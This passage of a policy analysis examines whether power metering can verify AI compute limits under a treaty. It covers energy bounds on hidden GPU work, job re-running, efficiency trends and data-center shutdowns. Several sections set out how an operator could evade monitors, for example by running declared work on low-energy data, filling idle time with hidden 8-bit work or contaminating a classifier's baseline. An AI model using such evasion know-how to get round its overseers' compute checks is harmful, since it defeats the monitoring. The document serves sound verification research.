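Kimpson and colleagues found r_hidden by adding increasing numbers of hidden multiplications to a ten-second recording and measuring the rise in energy. The rise per operation is smaller than the chip's average energy per operation, because the average includes overhead that the chip would have drawn anyway. This overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and the team widened the range by 5 percent at each end to allow for meter error.

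If declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity for one second, it performs 131 trillion operations. This work would use 287 joules with the most power-hungry data but uses only 144 with zeros, which leaves 143 joules for hidden work. A low overhead frees another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, these 184 joules can power about 361 trillion hidden operations. The declared work also takes at least 42 percent of the second, and in the other 58 percent the chip has time for 362 trillion 8-bit operations. Both limits are about 1.16 times the chip's capacity of 312 trillion operations, so β is 1.16.

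This is the worst case, because the operator would have less spare energy if it declared less work and less spare time if it declared more. But an ordinary job could easily come close to this case, since MIRI's draft assumes that chips achieve about half their theoretical speed.

### Between 0.41 and 1.16

A β of 1.16 means that the energy total cannot rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the declared format if it had done nothing else. This is possible only because the hidden operations use a format that runs twice as fast. The figure also assumes that the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work. Without that confirmation, the energy per declared operation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, and the energy limit would hardly restrict the operator.

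In some ways a β of 1.16 is too pessimistic. It combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, and a real schedule may not be able to achieve all three. It also uses NVIDIA's published top speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, β falls to 0.91. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, it falls to 0.66. They consider 16-bit numbers likely for secret training of a leading model, but MIRI's draft assumes training in 8-bit numbers, so a verifier should not count on the hidden work being 16-bit.

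One experiment compared two ten-second runs to see how much computing an operator could hide in practice. In the honest run, the chip did the declared work on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, then filled the remaining time with hidden 8-bit work until it had used almost as much energy as in the honest run. In one comparison, the two totals were 1,291 and 1,279 joules. The largest hidden load that passed the verifier's test was 41% of the chip's capacity, nearly twice the declared work.

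However, the hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about as little as multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured layers of a real language model processing real text, and these used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy used for the 0.41 would be enough for only about 0.09. The experiment proves that an energy total does not determine the number of operations, but nobody has hidden a useful training run of that size this way.

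### Which checks bring the bound down

A verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared job or by making assumptions about the hidden one. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| the energy the declared work should use, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
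| hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the language-model layers | 0.071 |
| the chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the job works because the verifier uses the same data as the operator, so an operator who ran the declared job on zeros can no longer pass it off as a job on random numbers. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. On three other A100s, the energy figures agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. If the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be 0.54.

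The figures marked "at the same clock speed" in the table depend on the verifier knowing the operator's clock speed. Without that knowledge, re-running the job barely helps, and β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions, the site might have to lock its clocks, or the chips might report their clock speed in a form that the operator can't forge. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready for use, so every figure below 1.16 in the table applies to a possible future system.

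The last two rows also rest on assumptions about the evader that no instrument can confirm. The first assumption is reasonable if the aim is to catch useful AI work, but Kimpson and colleagues measured only two versions of one layer and don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy. If every condition holds, a β of 0.059 means that hidden work could use at most about 6 percent of the chip's capacity. Most of that 6 percent comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would cut β to 0.030.

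### Recognizing training and measuring its amount

These weak results are consistent with the high accuracy researchers have achieved in recognizing training, because identifying the kind of work is a different task from measuring its amount. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separates training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy using only the shape of the fluctuations in the current, not their overall strength, whereas the bound β uses only the total energy.

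When the operator has to declare its work, the shape of the power signal can also help reveal undeclared training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 chip while it was idle or running declared inference, and fitted a model only to those recordings. The model flags anything that looks different from them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

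The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The chip also ran only a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

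An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, but does not show how much. The monitor may also miss hidden work of the same kind as the declared work, such as an unapproved model answering requests alongside an approved one. It also cannot show whether a permitted training run has exceeded a treaty's limit. In these cases, the verifier needs to know the amount of computing done.

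When no one is trying to disguise a training run, its energy use is a fairly good guide to the amount of computing it did. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a project supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, estimated the FLOP of 88 small training jobs on two older NVIDIA V100 chips. Power readings alone gave a median error of 12.9 percent, and a small neural network that used additional readings reduced it to 10.4 percent. All the jobs used 16-bit numbers and similar random data, which kept the energy per operation fairly stable. When the researcher changed the jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 percent under the most effective strategy, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. Six-second pauses also made the monitoring software count one job as four, which would be an easy way to stay under a limit on the computing in each run.

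### From one chip to a data center

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter. They took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which a verifier could not trust. A meter on the power supply would also register cooling and conversion losses, which change with the weather and the load. Random errors average out over time, but a constant error does not. If the meter at a 100-megawatt site always read half a percent low, it would miss 500 kilowatts, enough to complete a run that MIRI's draft bans in about a month of computing.

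They also assume that the declared work took place, which matters even more. If the 131 trillion declared operations in the example never ran, the operator could use all 328 joules for other work, which is more than the chip would need to run the 8-bit operations that use the least energy for the entire second. The energy total would look normal even though all of the chip's work was undeclared.

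All the measurements come from A100s, which date from 2020, and newer chips will have different values. The clock also stayed within 3 percent of one speed, so 1.16 may be too low for an operator who can choose the clock speed freely. Nobody can yet calculate β for a real data center, because there is no formula for a whole site. An operator with thousands of chips can decide which of them do the declared work and in which format, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how much more undeclared computing this allows.

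Even a low β might not rule out a treaty violation at the largest sites, because β is a fraction and treaty limits are fixed amounts. If the β of 0.059 held at a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in two days. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the same run would take more than six months.

### Re-running the declared work

Someone has to check that the declared jobs are real. The most developed plan for this is in Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Devices on the network cables record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data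 center. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply some of these computers, which repeat the calculation, compare their results and release little more than a verdict.

Random samples keep the cost down. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified 1 percent of the records. If the operator falsified only 0.1 percent, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center. But the computers can repeat a calculation exactly only if the operator has logged details such as the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. Guards and cameras also have to make sure no data bypasses the recording devices. Cankaya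 presents the system as a draft for others to criticize, and nobody has built all of it.

Sampling also misses any job that left no record. The recording devices make such a job less useful, since its results have to leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes such devices, acknowledges that they hinder the removal of results but do not directly prevent secret computing. Cankaya also suggests filling all unused memory with random data and checking that it is still there, which would leave a hidden job little memory to run in.

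A power meter is a useful addition because unrecorded work still uses energy. The re-runs show that the declared work took place and how much energy it should have used, and comparing that figure with the meter reading shows whether much energy is unaccounted for. A surplus would not prove a violation, since a fault or a mistake in the records could also cause it, but inspectors could use it to choose which servers and days to examine. A counter on the chip would measure operations directly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such counters would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common, whereas coarse power monitoring is possible now.

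A power meter gives the clearest evidence when the operator claims that a chip is doing no work. Even then, if an A100 is switched on, uncertainty about its overhead could hide useful work equal to about 5 percent of its capacity, assuming that work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model layers. A chip without power can't do any hidden work, so a treaty that relied on meters would benefit from requiring operators to switch off unused chips.

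## Whether energy use still tracks what a model can do

Meters and satellites measure how much computing takes place, but a treaty on dangerous AI tries to limit what models can do. For years the two went together, because the most capable models also took the most computing to train. The link is now weakening, as chips do more computing per watt and developers need less computing to reach the same capability.

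Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that these gains multiply. They found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law would have improved hardware 11-fold.

### More computing per watt

Scher and Thiergart's estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6 times a year may be too high for recent chips. Servers with H100s provide about 780 H100-equivalents per megawatt at full load. Stargate Abilene, whose chips are roughly two years newer, provides 1,240, which is a 1.6-fold improvement over that whole period. The comparison is rough, partly because the H100 figure leaves out the network between servers.

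The choice of chip can affect computing capacity per megawatt as much as the chip's age does. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center by IT power is the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, or over a third more computing capacity on 9 percent less power.

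If a treaty controlled the chip factories, the owner of a hidden site would have trouble getting newer chips and would gain little from this trend. Better training methods are harder to control, because they also work on old hardware.

### The sixfold estimate

The usual figure for progress in training methods comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, gets 2.65. They then related capability to training computation:

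C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability and F is the FLOP used to train it. The slope k is the capability gained from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in each family share methods and data. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 to C.

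Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, ln(F) can then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means F can fall about sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on k, and each Llama family supplied only four models. The three families give yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no gain) to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which they did not have enough data to test.

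Someone evading a treaty would want to train on as little hardware as possible, so it matters how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. But these runs were at most one hundred-thousandth the size of the smallest run that MIRI's draft agreement would ban, and companies may have better methods than those they publish.

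Some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. He expects this dependence on scale to have little effect on how fast AI would improve with a fixed amount of computing. It could matter more for an evader who tries to reproduce an old model with far less computation than its developer used.

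Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so efficiency is not necessarily improving seven times faster. Broader measures of capability have not accelerated as much, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

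### What happens to a 100-megawatt task

Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 100 megawatts for three months today. If the computation required falls sixfold a year, the same task needs about 17 megawatts after one year and 3 megawatts after two. The table compares this with other rates. Its last two columns give the time until the task needs less than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites begin to find data centers reliably, and the time until it fits on a 26-kilowatt cluster of 16 H100s.

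| Yearly fall in computation | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to 10 MW | Time to 26 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 67 MW | 44 MW | 5.7 years | 20 years |
| 3-fold (an older estimate) | 33 MW | 11 MW | 2.1 years | 7.5 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 17 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1 models only) | 5 MW | 0.25 MW | 9 months | 2.8 years |

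The example assumes that the chips stay the same, that the run still takes three months, that the evader has the newest methods and that these methods work equally well at every size. It also ignores the limited memory of a small cluster. Newer chips would make the power needed fall faster. An operator who let the run take ten times as long would need a tenth of the power from the start.

A treaty could slow the fall by restricting research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to

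(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a treaty cut research computing to a tenth and left labor unchanged, progress would slow to about 35 percent of its former speed. The power needed for a given task would then fall 1.9-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the 100-megawatt task would still need 28 megawatts after two years. If research labor also fell to a tenth, the yearly fall would be only 1.2-fold. The formula is a simplification, and AI agents that do research make labor harder to limit. A treaty also could not undo discoveries that companies had already made but not published, and an evader might steal them.

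Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers must either monitor a large share of the world's computing from the start or widen their monitoring over time. Widening it would mean covering smaller and smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find using power data.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the best evidence yet that a leading model does not need a record amount of computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without any single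 run above 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic can count its own computation, so the statement does not depend on a statistical model like the one Ho and colleagues used. But it gives only an upper limit, and the word "most" means the company's largest models may have used more. It also covers only the training runs, not the experiments that made them possible.

Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours. Colossus 2 could finish it in about 25 hours. Spread over 90 days, the run would need about 13,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 11 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. Training with 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers would roughly double the power needed. A developer could therefore train a model near the frontier in three months with one or two percent of the power of the largest sites, in a data center just large enough for satellites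 to detect.

Fixed thresholds in law have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, as 机器之心 notes. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. The European Union already uses 10^25 for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 because training runs keep growing. A threshold that rises with the largest runs will miss increasingly capable models.

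In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities take. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

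A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times the computation at which MIRI's draft would ban training, so the draft's limit would still stop such a run today. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft allows without registration, could then train it in two more years. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the computation needed would take more than 11 years to fall that far.

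### Why the leading companies still use so much power

Companies have not used these savings to shrink their data centers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and produce training data.

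Finding a better method usually means trying many that fail. A state that wanted to overtake everyone else in secret would need computing for all those experiments, which would make it easier to find than if it did only the final training run. Someone who only wanted to match an existing model could skip most of the experiments if the methods were public or stolen.

Running a model for many users also takes a lot of power. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month. That is about 60 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, or more if some of the chips were doing other work. At 60 tokens per second per chip, a 16-chip cluster could process around 1,000 tokens a second, which is far too few for a popular chatbot but might be enough for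 a small group of AI agents looking for weaknesses in software.

Power monitoring is therefore better at showing whether large companies are still advancing rapidly than at preventing others from matching a known capability. Even at large companies, a site's total power use does not show how much goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

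### When running a model is part of training it

Many treaty proposals restrict training but allow inference. Reinforcement learning makes the two hard to distinguish. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that most of the computation goes into producing and scoring the attempts, which is inference. The same chips do much the same calculations when a model answers customers.

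A treaty could not ignore reinforcement learning, because a limit on pretraining alone would probably push developers toward it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than either but scored only 137. These figures come from 机器之心's report on Kaplan's article.

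If a treaty counted only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, most of reinforcement learning would fall outside the limit. Counting the model's attempts at tasks as well would close that gap. Companies can do this, since Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. A verifier would find it harder, because power draw does not show whether an answer is for training or for a customer. Even the operator may not know yet, since it can save the answers it gives customers and train on them months later. A meter that identifies training by its pulsing power draw would register reinforcement learning mostly as inference, and an operator could also divide the work between declared and undeclared sites.

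One remedy is to account for nearly all the inference at a declared site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that this check would slow training substantially only if verifiers matched more than 95 percent of the computation to declared requests. Energy readings alone are far less precise than that. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that an A100 could still hide work equal to 34 percent of its capacity after a verifier had re-run the declared work at the same clock speed.

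A treaty could instead cap the total power of each site, whatever the computing is for. An operator could not get around the cap by describing training as inference, but the cap would also restrict services the treaty meant to allow. The cap would have to fall as methods improved, or the same megawatts would produce a more capable model each year.

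## What happens when power or cooling is cut

A cap on a site's power only works if someone can cut off a site that exceeds it, and an emergency stop would depend on the same ability. Accidents, storms and grid shortages have shown what such cuts do to data centers. When grid power fails, batteries and generators often keep all the computing running, but densely packed AI servers stop within seconds or minutes if they lose coolant. In either case, the operator can usually resume the work later or continue it at another site.

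### From batteries to diesel

When grid power fails, data centers first rely on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). *Incident Review*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the main types. Central units of 2 to 5 megawatts each supply part of a building from a bank of batteries, while units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit inside the racks. Both only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts. A third type stores energy in a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

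ACHR News, a trade publication for the cooling industry, gives a deliberately pessimistic timeline for a conventional air-cooled data center. The first generator supplies power 10 seconds after the grid fails, and fans and pumps restart at 20 seconds. The chillers have power again after 45 seconds but take several minutes to reach full output. Full cooling returns after eight and a half minutes. The servers are meant to keep running throughout.

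Generators then run for as long as they have fuel. A large diesel generator produces a little under 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 100-megawatt site burns about 27,000 liters an hour, nearly a full tanker truck. Operators commonly store enough for one to three days and arrange deliveries for longer outages. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), a Virginia data center with no grid supply lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on backup diesel generators. Residents complained of burning lungs and noise.

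A site running on generators draws nothing from the grid, so the utility's meter reads zero while the chips keep computing. An inspector confirming a shutdown would have to check the generators too, or put meters on the servers.

Backup equipment also fails. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid power swings from AI work are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, describe a UPS fault that stopped every chiller and water pump. The data center overheated, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. Such failures make it hard to predict how long a particular site would keep running.

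### AI sites without full backup

Some of the newest AI sites have much less backup power than a bank's data center. According to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026), clusters of AI chips in countries with reliable grids often run without enough diesel generators to carry the full computing load. Operators reserve batteries and generators for storage, networking and the systems that coordinate jobs, because a failure there could destroy data or disrupt the whole site.

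Microsoft built its Fairwater site near Atlanta without on-site generators or a UPS for the AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the local grid is reliable enough for the site to reach 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site at 321 megawatts of IT power and 374,000 H100-equivalents.

If the grid connection failed there, most of the chips would stop almost at once. That speed would matter in an emergency, because a site of this size could take only about 45 minutes to finish a training run that MIRI's draft agreement bans. The saved model would probably survive, since storage equipment usually has its own backup power.

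Microsoft left out the backup power to save money and build faster, and other companies have the same incentive wherever the grid is reliable. A treaty could encourage this, or require operators to report how long each site can run its chips without the grid. Sites that generate their own power, by contrast, may have no grid supply to cut.

### When the coolant stops

A chip without coolant heats up until it slows itself down (throttles) or shuts off to avoid damage. How long this takes depends mainly on how much air or liquid is nearby to absorb the heat. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates the time for several kinds of liquid cooling. The figure for air comes from *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research by ASHRAE, an association of heating and cooling engineers.

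| Type of cooling | How it works | Time before a loss of cooling affects the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Air | fans blow cool air through the servers | at least 1 minute, often several |
| Cold plates | liquid flows through metal plates on the chips | seconds |
| Two-phase cold plates | the liquid boils on the plate and carries away more heat | about 30 to 60 seconds |
| Immersion tank | servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity | minutes, sometimes tens of minutes |

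A rough calculation shows why cold plates allow so little time. The racks at Fairwater Atlanta draw about 140 kilowatts each. If cold plates remove 80 percent of that heat and each rack contains 20 liters of water, the water would warm by about 1.3°C every second after the flow stopped, since heating a liter of water by 1°C takes 4.2 kilojoules. The water touching the chips would heat up even faster.

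Liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle about 30 seconds after coolant flow stopped, according to measurements reported by ASHRAE. Those servers were designed for no more than 160 watts each, and a single H100 draws more than four times as much. Nobody has published comparable measurements for current AI racks, which is partly why ASHRAE asked for the research.

A loss of grid power can cause a cooling failure. Davis and Bizo found that most data centers save money by putting the servers on a UPS but not the cooling. Air-cooled servers can tolerate the wait for the generators, which may last up to a minute. Servers with cold plates may not, so their operators may need to put the coolant pumps on a UPS too.

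Cooling failures can last much longer than this first minute. On November 28, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than 10 hours. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), the building never lost power. Staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for freezing weather, the cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose. CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed. The exchange had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because early information suggested the outage would be short.

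The closest known case at a frontier AI site is Stargate Abilene, where winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware. Only two of the eight buildings were running AI work at the time, so the outage stopped at most about 206 megawatts of working IT power. Neither Oracle nor the site's developer, Crusoe, has published a detailed account, so it is unclear how quickly the servers stopped or whether any chips were damaged.

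### Gigawatts gone from the grid within seconds

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid because the data centers' own controls switched them to backup power. NERC found that the utility had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. Some data centers' controls count disturbances and, after too many, keep a site on backup until someone switches it back by hand.

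A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the grid voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell 3.8 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The two losses add up to slightly more than the net drop, perhaps because some load had already returned.

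These events are the best evidence that cutting a data center off from the grid does not stop it. The buildings switched to backup power as intended, which removed as much demand from the grid as several of the biggest AI campuses use. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon, explains that owners choose such sensitive settings because losing a rack of servers is very expensive and switching to batteries costs nothing.

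For the grid, however, a sudden loss of demand is dangerous. Power plants briefly produce more power than is being used, which pushes the frequency above its normal 60 hertz. The voltage also rises because less current flows through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause more customers and generators to disconnect. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage reached 7 percent above normal. In 2026 PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the permitted limits, but neither event caused a blackout.

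An order to shut down many AI sites at the same moment could cause a bigger imbalance. The sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined facility power of 20.4 gigawatts, more than five times the 3,800 megawatts lost in Virginia in July 2026, although they are spread over several grids. Staggering the shutdown would reduce the imbalance. If the Virginia load had disconnected gradually over half an hour, power plants would have had to cut their output by about 127 megawatts a minute, which is routine for a grid of that size. But in half an hour, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about a sixth of a banned training run.

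Restoring the power needs similar care, because if gigawatts of load came back without coordination, demand could jump faster than power plants could respond. Battery systems usually return their load to the grid moments after the voltage recovers, but staff have to switch most flywheel systems back by hand.

According to Savalia, a NERC alert in May 2026 asked grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings and how quickly the sites disconnect and return. With these records, an emergency authority may be able to estimate how much load a site is likely to drop and how it would come back, which nobody knew in 2024. NERC has also drafted criteria for registering large computing sites, starting at 20 megawatts.

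### Deliberate cuts in Texas and Kazakhstan

Grid operators also cut customers off on purpose when there is too little power, a practice called load shedding. Early on February 15, 2021, the Texas grid came within minutes of collapse because a winter storm had frozen so many power plants and gas supplies. The operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers and announced that day that the cuts totaled about 10,500 megawatts, enough to power some two million homes. The cuts later peaked at 20,000 megawatts.

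The cuts lasted nearly three days and left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power. Texas counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold in unheated homes. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long. But they switched off whole neighborhood lines at a time, and so many lines had to stay on for hospitals and other essential users that too few were left to rotate.

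Texas showed that a grid operator can order gigawatts of demand off the grid within hours, but that this works badly when the switches control whole areas instead of individual customers. This is less of a problem for large AI sites because they usually have their own substation, which a utility can disconnect without affecting the neighbors, although a site with generators would have kept running through the Texas outages.

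During a winter power shortage in late January 2022, Kazakhstan's national grid operator singled out cryptocurrency mines and cut off their power across the country. Kazakhstan had attracted many of the bitcoin miners who left China and had about 18 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in August 2021. In February 2022, the energy ministry reported that officials had disconnected another 13 mines with a combined 202 megawatts.

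Bitcoin mines were easy targets for power cuts, because they rarely have enough generators to replace the grid and no hospital depends on them. The cuts stopped the mines, and some owners shipped their machines to other countries. The Bitcoin network kept running without these mines, much as an AI service can keep running when it loses one of its sites.

### Cuts by agreement

Data center operators increasingly agree to reduce their power draw when the grid is short of power. This practice, called demand response, usually slows computing instead of stopping it. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial on 256 chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. All jobs finished within the agreed limits.

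Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested faster and longer cuts on a 130-kilowatt cluster in London. Over five days of training and other AI work, the UK's National Grid and an industry research institute sent the cluster 22 requests, some without warning. In a replay of a 2019 emergency, it cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40 percent in about a minute and sustained cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. It met all of the more than 200 power targets in the requests.

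The trial came from Emerald AI, which sells the software, and used a cluster hundreds of times smaller than a 100-megawatt site. Still, larger sites could plausibly cut power as quickly, since the software mainly pauses jobs and reduces the chips' power use. The cuts were limited because the trial aimed to protect important jobs. An operator willing to pause every job could presumably cut power much further.

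Google has the largest known commitment of this kind. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, reports that the company has included 1 gigawatt of demand response in its long-term power contracts, and names five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Google can delay AI jobs or move them to another data center, but only at some locations.

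*How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Google won't disclose the exact terms on which it must reduce power. How quickly it must respond, and for how long, is therefore unknown. Google reduced power at an Oklahoma data center at a utility's request during a winter storm in early 2026. In return for reducing power when asked, it mainly gets a faster grid connection.

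The cuts that utilities want would hardly delay an AI project. Wittenberg cites a Duke University study which found that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly energy use. That equals about 22 hours at full power each year, spread over cuts that average 1.7 hours each. Even a 40 percent cut in computing would lengthen a banned training run on 100,000 H100s from just under three hours to just under five. Cutting power by 40 percent would probably slow the run less than that, because chips do more computing per watt at lower clock speeds.

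The operator also decides which jobs to slow. In London, the software protected high-priority work, and a company might well give a secret training run the highest priority. The utility's meter would show only that total power use had fallen. Demand response is therefore useful mainly because it gives data center operators working controls and a communication link to the grid operator. A treaty could build on these if it also required data center operators to be able to cut their power to zero.

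### Why an interruption is not a halt

Developers of large models expect interruptions, so they regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. If the power fails, the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 2.5 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*.

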